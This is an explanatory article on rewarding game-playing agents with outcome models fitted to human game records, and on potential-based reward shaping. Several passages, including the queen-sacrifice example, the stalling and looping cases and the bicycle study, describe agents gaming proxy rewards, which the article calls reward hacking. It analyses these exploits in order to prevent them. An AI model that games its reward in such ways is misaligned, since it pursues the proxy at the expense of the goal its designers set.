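# Reward functions learned from human game records, and the risk of optimising a proxy for winning

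## Why game agents are given rewards beyond winning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers have used it to train players of backgammon, Go, mahjong and the team video game Dota 2. The obvious reward in a game is the result. This win signal is exact, but it comes only at the end, and the agent can learn very little from it about any single move. Designers therefore often add rewards that arrive sooner.

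Such rewards can come from an outcome model, which is fitted to records of human games and predicts the result from the position. An agent rewarded by this model learns to reach positions that the model rates as winning. These positions are usually good, but a training process that searches hard for high ratings can find positions that are rated highly and are not good.

### Reinforcement learning in one game

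*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In AlphaGo's set-up, a state is a board position, including whose turn it is. An action is a legal move, and a typical position has about 250. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing moves, written p(a|s), the probability of playing move a in state s. The reward is zero until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

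The return is the sum of rewards that an agent collects over an episode, here one game. Later rewards may count for less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step t as

Z_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t} r_T

where T is the last step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return from the start of the episode. The expected return from some later state, if the agent keeps to a given policy, is the value of that state under that policy.

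When the only reward is the win signal and γ is 1, the return is the result of the game. With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no draws, the expected return is twice the probability of winning, minus one, so maximising the expected return also maximises the probability of winning.

AlphaGo's policy was first trained to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It then improved through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Silver and colleagues chose each opponent at random from a pool of past versions, because a policy that plays only against its latest version can overfit to that opponent.

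### The credit problem

After each self-play game, the AlphaGo team changed the weights of the policy network (call them ρ) for every move the agent had made, in proportion to

∂ log p(a_t|s_t)/∂ρ · z

where z is the result, +1 or −1. The first factor is the direction that makes the move more probable. The second is the same for the whole game. So after a win every move becomes somewhat more likely, including the blunders that the opponent failed to punish, and after a loss every move becomes less likely, including the best ones. The method still works on average, since good moves turn up in more wins than losses, but the average takes a great many games to emerge.

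An agent rewarded only for winning can need many games to learn which of two moves is better. Suppose one move wins 51% of the time and the other 50%. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, their average results differ by 0.02, while the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 1. To detect the difference at two standard errors in just one position, the agent would need about 20,000 games with each move.

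It is hard to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Pignatelli and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem and trace it back to 1961. Longer games make it worse, because more decisions share each result. Silver and colleagues put a chess game at about 80 moves and a Go game at about 150. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports approximately 20,000 steps per game for OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the Dota 2 world champions that year.

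A more basic problem is that a weak agent never wins a hard game. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) followed four kinds of language-model agent through 75 games each of Four in a Row, a small version of Othello and a game called CircleCat. No agent won any of the last ten games of any run. If only wins are rewarded, such an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, even when its play improves.

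Discounting does not solve this, because it gives later moves more credit than earlier ones without separating good moves from bad. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) used a discount factor of 0.8 with a reward at the end of the game. A move ten steps before the end then receives about 11% of the final reward, and a move fifty steps before the end receives about one part in 70,000.

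### Where extra rewards come from

The oldest approach is to write the rewards by hand. OpenAI's Dota 2 team wanted a policy that maximised the probability of beating professional players. Berner and colleagues report that in practice the team maximised a reward with additional signals for events such as characters dying and resources being collected. The team wrote this reward at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. It found the additional signals important for successful training.

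Some hand-written rewards are meant only to keep training stable, without favouring any particular way of playing. For example, *MARSHAL* (2025), which trained language models through self-play, kept the game result as the main signal and added a reward of 0.05 for an answer in the correct format, a penalty of 10 for an invalid answer, and a penalty for long-winded answers.

A second source of rewards is the record of how human games ended. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 256 million chess positions from the website Lichess, along with the moves people played and the results of the games. Among other things, the network estimates the expected result from a position, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. They built it to advise human players, and using such a model as a reward takes a further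 step. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) took that step for mahjong in *Suphx*, where they rewarded their agent for each round according to the change it made in the predicted final result.

The third source is how people play, regardless of who wins. A model can be trained on human games to predict the next move. AlphaGo's imitation network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time on games outside its training data. A designer could turn such a model into a reward by giving the agent a small reward for each move that the model rates as likely for a strong human.

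Some reward functions combine imitation with game results. In *CoupVisor* (2026), a study of the bluffing card game Coup, one version of the reward gives the agent +1 when its action matches the one in a game log and the player who took that action went on to win. Another version, written by hand, rewards the agent for gaining coins and eliminating opponents. The paper's central finding is that the choice of reward, not the learning algorithm, determined which learned policy won.

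The teacher in such schemes can be a program instead of a human. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) rewarded a language model for choosing Go moves that the engine KataGo ranked highly and for estimating KataGo's win rates accurately. Much recent work uses predictions from engines or bots in this way, and the results may not hold when the predictions come from a model of human games.

### Three uses of an outcome model

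A designer who has an outcome model can put it in any of three places:

- in the reward, so that the agent collects the model's predictions;
- inside the learning algorithm, as an estimate of the reward still to come;
- in search, to judge positions that the agent is considering.

The agent is trained to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, so a prediction changes that objective only if it is added to the reward.

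*VAM* (2026), a chess study, rewards an agent for the predicted result of a game. The chess engine Stockfish estimates the chances of a win and of a draw after a move, and the reward for the move is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. The paper calls this an "expected-score proxy". The agent receives it for reaching a highly rated position, regardless of what would have happened later in the game. Adding predictions to the reward for winning also changes the objective, although one form of addition leaves the best policy unchanged.

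Inside the learning algorithm, the simplest use is as a baseline. On a second pass through training, Silver and colleagues replaced z in their update with z − v(s), where v(s) is the model's estimate of the result from the position. Winning from a position that was already won now teaches the agent almost nothing, and winning from a bad one teaches it a lot. The change gave a small boost in performance. It could not shift the target, because the extra term averages to zero over the moves available:

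Σ_a p(a|s) · ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ · v(s) = v(s) · ∂/∂ρ Σ_a p(a|s) = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so their total never changes, however bad v is. A poor baseline makes learning noisier but does not change its average direction.

A critic goes further by substituting its estimate for part of the result, so that the agent can learn from a move before the game is over. Pape (2026), in *Yahtzee*, describes the standard trade-off: full returns are unbiased but vary a great deal, while returns completed with an estimate vary much less but inherit the estimate's errors. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) trains its network towards a weighted mixture of later predictions and, once the game has finished, the actual outcome.

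A critic does not change the agent's stated objective, which is still to win, but an inaccurate critic may change what the agent learns. The usual remedy is to keep refitting the critic to the agent's own results. A critic that is fitted once to human games and then frozen is not corrected in this way.

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game, that was trained with a learned judge of positions. The judge was trained on games by bots and by the agent itself, so it is not a model of human results. A move is credited with the later changes in the judge's rating and, finally, with the gap between the actual score and the last rating. Each successive term is weighted by a further power of a number λ. At λ = 1 the intermediate ratings cancel and the judge is only a baseline, but a slightly lower λ can make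 it the main source of credit. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.9, so for a move twenty steps before the end, the final gap has a weight of about 12% and most of the credit comes from the judge.

In search, the agent uses the model while choosing a move. AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations and scored each position it reached by averaging the network's prediction with the result of a fast simulated game from that position. The version with this equal weighting won at least 95% of games against versions with other weightings. A prediction error during search can make the agent lose a game, but the agent gets no reward from the error.

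### Winning against whom

A win rate is the share of games that a policy wins against a stated set of opponents, with a draw usually counted as half a win. It means little unless the opponents are known. AlphaGo running on one machine won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, but a version running on many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time. OpenAI Five won both its games against the world champions. When OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games but lost to 29 teams. The win rate counts 3,140 games abandoned by the human side as wins.

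The win signal also depends on who is playing. Berner and colleagues wanted to beat professionals, but their agent trained against its current self in 80% of games and against older versions of itself in the rest. A model of human results adds another set of players, because its predictions are based on games between the people in the records.

A proxy reward is optimised in place of the goal it is meant to stand for. The score shown during a game is a familiar example. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of positions in eight strategy games and found that the position with the higher current score led to the worse outcome in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. Under Freeciv's default rules, the share was 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. This makes sense because a player who is investing in growth has a low score early on.

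Predicted winning should be a better proxy than a running score, because the model was fitted to game results. But those results come from games between people, and an agent in training will reach positions that those people never reached. It will also be rewarded for finding positions that the model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its proxy reward in a way that fails to serve, or harms, the true goal. A weak agent may still need a reward on every move to reach its first win, so it is important to know when maximising predicted winning leads to actual wins.

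## What a model of human game results measures

To build an outcome model, a designer labels every position in a large set of recorded games with the result of its game and fits a function, now usually a neural network, to predict the label. Chess models differ in how they express the result. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) trains its network to output one number (1 if White won, 0 for a draw, −1 if Black won) and penalises the squared error, while *Chessformer* (2026) has separate outputs for win, draw and loss. The basic method is much older. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, a 1995 study of Othello, labelled positions by the final result, following work from 1988.

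### The average result in the records

Let s be a position and z the result for one of the players, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose the model gives the number c to position s. Its average squared error on the recorded games that passed through s is

E[(z − c)² | s] = Var(z | s) + (E[z | s] − c)²

The first term is the spread of the results, which no prediction can reduce. The second is zero when c equals E[z | s], the average result of those games, so a sufficiently flexible model with enough data will approach that average. A model that predicts separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss approaches the share of each in the records, and these shares give the same average.

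This average depends on who was playing. If k stands for a pair of players, then

E[z | s] = Σ_k P(k | s) · V_k(s)

Here V_k(s) is the expected result when pair k plays on from s, and P(k | s) is that pair's share of the recorded games that reached s. The sum is the human value of the position, the expected result if people like those in the records played the game out. This value can mislead an agent, because the agent does not play like the people whose results V_k describes and may reach s for different reasons from the people counted in P(k | s).

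### Human value, best play and the agent's own play

Silver and colleagues distinguish the value of a position when both sides follow a given policy from its optimal value, which is the result under perfect play by everyone. Under perfect play a chess position is won, drawn or lost, with nothing in between. Human value can be anything from 0 to 1, because people choose different moves at different times and make mistakes. When it is the player's turn, human value is an average over the moves that this player might choose:

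V_k(s) = Σ_a π_k(a | s) · V_k(s_a)

where π_k(a | s) is the probability of move a and s_a is the position after it. Best play replaces the average with the maximum. A player's own mistakes pull human value down and the opponent's mistakes push it up, so it can lie on either side of the best-play value.

Suppose a chess position has one winning move and every other move loses. If people find the winning move 40% of the time and always go on to win, the human value is 0.4, while the best-play value is 1. For an agent that picks at random among 30 legal moves, the value is at most about 0.03. Suppose a second, quiet position is drawn under best play, and people average 0.55 in it. A reward equal to human value would steer every agent towards the quiet position. That is the better choice for a person, but a perfect player should choose the first position because it can force a win there.

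The Othello study dealt with part of this difference by correcting its labels. A final result misrepresents best play whenever a player blundered later in the game, so the study used search to solve positions 20 moves before the end. Solving positions is much harder in the opening or middle of a large game.

The formula for the agent's value is the same as for human value, except that it uses the move probabilities of the agent and its actual opponent instead of those of human players. In general, the two values are equal only if the agent and its opponent play as people do wherever the choice of move affects the result.

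Narayanan and colleagues proved that if an assistant may override one move in a game, and the person then plays on alone, the best override is the move that leads to the highest human value. This move can differ from the engine's choice, because the person may not be able to follow up the engine's move. The proof fails if the assistant may override several moves, because play after the first override is then no longer purely human.

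An agent in training makes all of its own moves, which is far from the situation the proof covers. Human value may still work tolerably well for such an agent. In simulated chess games, Narayanan and colleagues found that choosing overrides by human value still beat their baselines when the assistant intervened on up to half of the moves. In 600 games with 20 people, their overrides significantly improved the results of weak and middling players, and for strong players they did about as well as the engine's. In all of these tests, however, a human or a model of one made at least half of the moves.

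Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo, which did all of its own playing, played better when its search used a value function derived from its self-play policy than when it used one derived from its weaker imitation policy. The two kinds of value may still be similar in ordinary positions. The self-play value network predicted the results of human expert games more accurately than the average of 100 fast simulated games from the same position.

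### Calibration

Designers often test an outcome model by checking whether its predictions match the observed frequencies. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the formal condition. A model f is calibrated if, for every value α that it outputs,

E[Y | f(X) = α] = α

where X is the input and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. In a game without draws, players should win 70% of the recorded positions that the model rates at 70%. *Maia-2* (2024), a chess model that takes player skill into account, makes this check by sorting its predictions into 100 bins between 0 and 1 and comparing them with the actual results.

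Calibration is a weak requirement. A model that predicted the overall average result for every position would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a reward. A better model can also be calibrated because its errors cancel. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of winning for two equally common groups of positions, but people win 90% of the time from the first group and 50% from the second. The average prediction is correct, but an agent that only reaches positions in the second group will get predictions that are 20 points too high.

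A prediction that is right for every position can also become wrong when someone acts on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study this problem in medicine, using a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest predicted survival, but they also respond best to radiotherapy. Without it, they die sooner, and the model's ranking of patients looks at least as accurate as before.

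The same paper proves that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every type of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The proof covers a case with one treatment, one yes-or-no feature and a past in which doctors treated everybody or nobody.

A similar problem arises with a game agent, though it changes many more decisions than that. If the agent learns to win from positions that people usually lose, the model's predictions for those positions become too low, even though the model was fitted correctly. If the agent is weaker than the people in the records, the predictions are too high. A model that is calibrated on human games may therefore be miscalibrated for the agent. The records also contain several other sources of error.

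### Player skill

Strong players win more often than weaker players and reach different positions. Anything that tends to appear in their games will be correlated with winning, whether or not it helps. Skill is a confounder here, meaning a third factor that affects both the position and the result.

The score in Rocket League, a video game in which teams of cars play football, is an example. After each goal, the ball goes back to the centre. Rolv-Arild's *Next Goal Predictor* estimates each team's chance of scoring at one-second intervals over the next minute or so. It was trained on about 14,000 hours of replays from the game's top rank and its championship series. One input is the goal difference, which users can "nullify" so that the model treats every score as level. The stated purpose is to remove a bias towards one team.

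Some invented numbers show where such a bias comes from. Suppose that half of all matches are even, so that each team has a 50% chance of scoring the next goal. In the other half one team is better and has an 80% chance. Before the first goal, a model that does not know which team is better should give each of them 50%. When a team scores, the probability that it is the better team in a mismatch rises from 25% to 40%, and the probability that it is the worse one falls from 25% to 10%. Its chance of scoring the next goal is now

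0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.59

After a goal, the ball returns to the centre and the cars to their own halves, but the correct prediction for human matches has gone up by nine points. When an agent plays an identical copy of itself, the true chance is still 50%. An agent rewarded with this prediction would therefore get extra reward after every goal for seeming to be the stronger team.

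Hiding the score removes this clue, but it also removes useful information, since being behind may change how a team plays. Other clues can remain. Hudl's *Introducing On-Ball Value (OBV)* describes the same difficulty in a model that values actions in real football. Stronger teams tend to keep the ball for longer, so a model that uses earlier play in a possession overvalues passes made in long possessions. Hudl compared versions with and without this history and found that the differences correlated with team strength. It built its own model to value each event independently of team strength.

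Players' skill can affect a model's estimates through the make-up of the data, even when the model has no information about the players. *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (Davis and Robberechts, 2024) examines models that predict whether a shot in football will become a goal. Good finishers take more shots, so the data over-represent them, although analysts usually read the prediction as the chance that an average player would score.

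To measure the effect, Davis and Robberechts started with roughly 43,000 shots, none of them by Lionel Messi, and added simulated shots by players who finish better than average. With 4,000 added shots from a player 25% better than average, Messi's total of goals above the model's expectation fell from 127.6 to 120.8, because the model now assigned higher scoring probabilities to the kinds of shots he takes. To remedy this, they calibrated the model separately within several groups of players. Compared with the calibrated model, the ordinary model had underestimated Messi's goals above expectation by 17%.

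In chess, a designer can give the model the players' ratings. Narayanan and colleagues did this, sampling players evenly between ratings of 400 and 2800, so their model can estimate human value at a chosen rating. This narrows the mixture of players behind each prediction, but the designer must then choose a rating for an agent that may play some kinds of position like a master and others like a beginner.

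A rating also leaves out parts of the players' situation, such as how much time they have left. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compares two versions of the same network trained on online games, one with clock information and one without. The version with clock information predicted 64.9% of results correctly, against 60.8% for the other, and much of the gap came from games in which a player was running out of time.

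They also examined positions in which a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions, and the model that was given the clock time blundered in 11.4%. When the researchers kept the boards the same but gave the model a comfortable amount of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The value of a board in human play therefore depends on how much time remains. A model without the clock averages over these cases, and that average does not describe an agent that is never short of time.

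### Positions that people choose to reach

If all the players in the records were equally good, skill would no longer confound the results, but players would still not enter positions at random. They avoid moves they expect to fail, so the records mostly show what happens when a risky move was a good idea.

Consider an invented set of 1,000 chess positions, each recorded just after a player gave up a queen. In 950 of them the sacrifice was sound, and the player won 95% of those games. In the other 50 it was a blunder, and the player won 5%. Suppose that the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, because the difference depends on a long sequence of forced moves. Its best prediction for all of them is

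(950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.905

Now take an agent that gives up its queen without calculating, so that only one sacrifice in 100 is sound. If it wins as often as people do after each kind of sacrifice, its win rate is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059

The model predicts a 90.5% chance of winning, but the agent wins 5.9% of the time. A test on human games would not reveal the problem, because the model is perfectly calibrated on those games. The people in the records had checked their sacrifices before making them, and the model attributes the benefit of that checking to the position itself. A reward based on the prediction would encourage the agent to give up its queen in almost any position.

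This error estimate assumes that the model cannot tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones. A large chess network can recognise many obvious blunders, and the error would be much smaller for those. But its training data still contain only 50 failed sacrifices, compared with 950 successful ones.

Designers sometimes make the selection stronger when they prepare the data. In *Rocket League esports*, Lee, Leo and Wang (2022) fitted a model of scoring chances to 60,341 moments at which a player attempted a shot, out of 657,897 in their raw data. That suited their purpose of assessing shooting, but if the model were used as a reward, it would lack data on the positions in which good players decided not to shoot. According to Dziwniel and Lu, the training data for the Maia chess models exclude all positions after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, which removes the time scrambles in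 which people play worst.

Resignation has a similar effect. When a player resigns, the game is recorded as a loss without being played out, so the label reflects the player's judgement that the game was lost. An agent that never resigns will often play on from such positions, against opponents that may not be able to convert them into wins.

### Many positions with one result

A recorded game supplies many positions but only one result. Consecutive positions in Go differ by a single stone and carry the same label, so a large network can learn to identify the game and output its memorised result.

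Silver and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo's value network on human games from the KGS server. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions held back for testing. The network had memorised game results instead of learning to evaluate new positions. Every position in a game shares the same result, so at about 150 moves a game, 30 million positions would have only around 200,000 results between them.

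The team then generated 30 million new positions through self-play, each from a separate game. The training error was now 0.226 and the test error 0.234, so the gap had almost closed. But Silver and colleagues had changed both who was playing and how many positions came from each game. The new network estimated the results of AlphaGo's own self-play policy rather than the results of human play.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) also took a single position from each game that its programs played, which avoids overfitting to the results. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that overfitting could instead be avoided by using a single network for both moves and values and giving the value error a low weight. The second approach suits human records better because it does not require millions of extra games.

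Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) measured how much information is lost because plays from the same game share a result in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*. They invented a simple version of American football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random, a touchdown is worth one point and a game lasts 56 plays. They could calculate the true chance of winning from any situation exactly and compare it with the estimates of a model fitted to simulated games.

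With 4,101 games, the size of a real data set covering 16 seasons, the model had about 230,000 plays to learn from. It was only as accurate as a model fitted to about 128,000 plays with independent results, which is 56% as many. With half as many games, that share fell to 31%. Brill and colleagues expect a greater loss in real football, which has far more possible situations.

Their results also show that AlphaGo's solution does not suit a fixed set of human games. Taking one play from each of 230,000 separate games would have been best. But when the number of games was fixed, keeping every play worked much better than keeping one per game, because the extra plays still exposed the model to more situations. A designer working from human records cannot generate more games, so they should generally keep the correlated positions and hold back whole games for testing.

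Correlation also makes a model's estimates look more precise than they are. A standard way to measure uncertainty is to refit the model many times on random resamples of the data. When Brill and colleagues resampled individual plays, their 90% intervals contained the true chance of winning only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games, and then plays within each game, raised this to 76%. To reach 90%, the intervals had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average. Many moves change the chance of winning by less than that, so a reward based on the change in prediction could often reflect estimation error more than the quality of the move.

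### Rare positions

An average accuracy score weights each kind of position by how often it appears in the records. In the simulated football games, the model's bias was much worse near the start of a game. Brill and colleagues point to two reasons: there are few examples of large early leads, and early plays are further from the final result.

Sampling error alone is large for rare positions. If people have reached a kind of position in 2,000 separate games and won half of them, the standard error of the estimated win rate is about 1 percentage point. With 20 games, it is about 11 percentage points. For a position unlike anything in the records, there are no results to average, so the prediction depends entirely on how the network extrapolates from other positions.

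Training does little to correct such errors. Suppose the queen sacrifices described above make up one in 1,000 recorded positions. Learning to separate the sound ones from the blunders perfectly would lower the overall mean squared error by only about 0.00004. A designer comparing a model that had learned this with one that had not would probably not notice the difference on held-out human games, although the second model would overrate a blundered queen by 85 points.

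An agent reaches positions with different frequencies than people do, and those frequencies change as it learns. Programs that generate their own data can collect new positions to match. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* did this repeatedly with the latest version of its network, partly to keep the data close to what the network would encounter in play. A designer using human records could do the same only by asking people to play out the agent's positions.

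## When an added reward leaves the best play unchanged

An outcome model fitted to human games will misjudge some of the positions an agent reaches. A designer can still add the model's predictions to the win signal without changing which play is best, as long as the added reward for each move is the change in the prediction, not the prediction itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for any function of the state, so the model does not have to be accurate.

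### The theorem and its proof

Reward shaping means adding rewards to the win signal to make learning faster. A potential function Φ gives each state a number, which here would be the predicted chance of winning. In potential-based shaping, a move from s to s' earns the extra reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor in the agent's return. Suppose a game starts in s_0 and ends in s_T after T moves. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

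[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^{T−1}[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential between the first and last positions appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets Φ to zero in all final positions, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent does not choose the starting position, so every policy receives the same amount. The shaping therefore shifts the expected returns of all policies equally and leaves their order unchanged.

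The same argument works from any later position. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from making move a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. With shaping it becomes

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the moves available in s lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

The proof holds even if Φ is wrong. Take the model that rates every position after a queen sacrifice at 0.905, even when the sacrifice was a blunder. Suppose that γ is 1 and the model rates the position before the sacrifice at 0.5. Blundering the queen then gives the agent an immediate shaping reward of 0.405. The potential has to fall from 0.905 to zero by the end of the game, which subtracts 0.905 and brings the shaping total to −0.5. A quiet move that keeps the rating at 0.5 adds nothing at first and subtracts 0.5 later, so its total is also −0.5. The rewards for the two moves therefore differ only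 in the win signal, which favours the quiet move.

This also means the win signal has to stay, because with only potential-based rewards, every policy would have the same return.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per step is harmless in Pape's version of Yahtzee, where every game has 39 steps, but in chess it would favour long games. Skalse and colleagues later worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

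### Three ways to reward the same prediction

Suppose an agent is in a position that the model rates at 0.9, and it can win immediately for a reward of 1. If the agent also receives the model's rating as a reward at every step, it will put off winning, because it can earn a reward of 90 by staying in such positions for 100 steps.

Discounting does not fix this. With γ = 0.99, the 100 steps still add up to about 57 points. Delaying a win by one step earns 0.9 and reduces the win's value from 1 to γ, so delaying gives a higher return whenever γ is above 0.1. Subtracting 1 from every prediction creates the opposite problem. The agent then loses 0.9 points per step in a position rated at 0.1. Defending it for 20 steps loses 18 points, far more than a win adds, so the agent does better by losing quickly.

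A designer might instead give reward only for rises in the prediction. An agent that moves back and forth between a position rated at 0.5 and one rated at 0.6 then gains 0.1 per loop, so ten loops give as much reward as a win. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report a well-known case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They gave an agent extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Such a loop increases total reward when riding towards the goal adds more than riding away subtracts.

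If the agent receives the full difference, it gains 0.1 on the way up and loses 0.1 on the way down. With γ = 1, the loop adds no net reward, and neither does waiting at 0.9. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general rule for γ = 1 that the shaping rewards around any cycle must add up to zero. When that holds and every state can be reached from every other, every route from one state to another has the same total shaping reward. The total from a fixed starting state to each state can then serve as that state's potential.

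With γ = 0.99, the loop that starts at 0.5 gives an added reward of about −0.01. This doesn't penalise looping overall, because the agent has to give up the 0.5 by the end of the game anyway, and the two-step delay reduces that later loss by exactly the same amount. The total is still −0.5.

### The conditions

#### The discount factor

The γ in the shaping formula has to match the γ in the return. A designer who discounts the return but rewards the plain change Φ(s') − Φ(s) can alter the best play. Suppose the agent is in a position where Φ is 0.9, in a game without a move limit. It can wait, or it can try a winning attempt that ends the game and succeeds 80% of the time. The attempt has an expected reward of 0.8 but loses 0.9 in potential, for a total of −0.1. Waiting forever earns 0, so the agent never tries to win.

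With the correct formula and γ = 0.99, each step of waiting brings a penalty of 0.009. Over an endless wait, the discounted penalties add up to 0.9, so the attempt is again the better choice.

#### The end of the game

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. This requirement also covers the last state of a training episode that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

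An outcome model does not automatically give finished games a potential of zero. If its only input is the board, it may rate a position at 0.8 even though the agent has just lost there on time. If the designer leaves these ratings in and γ is 1, that loss earns the agent 0 for the result plus 0.8 in leftover potential. A draw on a board rated at 0.2 earns 0.5 plus 0.2, or 0.7 in total, so the agent prefers the loss. The leftover potential would be harmless if the model rated every finished game by its true result, because it would then only double the reward for the result.

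#### Potentials that change during training

A frozen model of human games gives a fixed potential, as the original proof assumes, but many designers keep refitting the model. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change while the agent learns.

The added rewards can fail to cancel if the model changes during a game. Suppose a position has a potential of 0.6 when the agent enters it, and an update lowers this to 0.4 before the agent leaves. If the agent loses only 0.4 on leaving, it keeps 0.2 that should have cancelled. It has to lose the same 0.6 that it received on entering. A designer can avoid the problem by updating the model only between games.

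Some algorithms also learn repeatedly from stored moves, whose rewards may have been calculated with older versions of Φ. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) recalculated all stored shaping rewards each time they retrained the potential.

#### Dependence on history and on the chosen move

The proof requires only one number for each point in the game, so Φ may also depend on earlier moves or on the clock. Any series of bonuses can take potential-based form if the agent loses all of them at the end of the game, with each deduction scaled up to offset discounting. Without discounting, the agent that collected 90 points by stalling would lose 90 points when the game finished.

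In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted intrinsic-motivation rewards, such as bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, into potential-based form. In two small test environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

A potential that depends on the agent's next move needs a correction. A designer might use such a potential to include a model that predicts human moves, since the model gives each move a number Φ(s, a). The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s_0, a_0), which depends on the agent's first move, a_0. Suppose two moves have true values of 0.6 and 0.5 and potentials of 0.3 and 0.1. After shaping, their values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the worse move looks better. To choose correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each move's value before comparing them.

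#### Several players

The original theorem covers one agent in a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent is learning too. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the proofs to several agents. With several agents, shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

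If the opponents' policies stay fixed, potential-based shaping shifts the returns of all of a player's policies by the same amount, so the player's best reply does not change. This is true for every player, even if each has a different potential, so every equilibrium remains an equilibrium.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note that it can improve the final joint policy of several agents as well as their learning speed. In a two-player game like chess, which equilibrium the players reach matters little in theory, because all equilibria give the same expected result. It matters more for teammates who learn separately, because they can settle into a way of cooperating that none of them can improve alone, even though a better one exists.

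### Shaping as a first estimate

Potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent a different starting point. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each move in each state. After a move that earns r and leads to s', it changes the estimate by a fraction of the error

δ = r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One starts with the estimates Q_0(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s). Let ΔQ be the total change in an estimate since the start. The error for the learner with shaping is

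δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_{a'} [Q_0(s', a') + ΔQ(s', a')] − Q_0(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

The other learner has the same error, because its starting estimates already contain Φ(s') and Φ(s). If the two have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts and always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every move in a state, learners that choose by comparing moves will behave identically. Wiewiora points out that almost all selection rules in use work this way.

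When a designer uses an outcome model as a potential, the agent in effect starts with the model's predictions and corrects them from its own results, so the model's errors matter less as the agent learns. This equivalence between adding a potential and starting from its values is exact for an agent that stores its estimates in a table and has a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that it does not extend to potentials that change.

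A related identity holds for AlphaGo's training method. With γ = 1 and final potentials of zero, the shaped return from step t is z − Φ(s_t), where z is the game's result. Adding a potential in this method therefore has the same effect as using Φ as a baseline.

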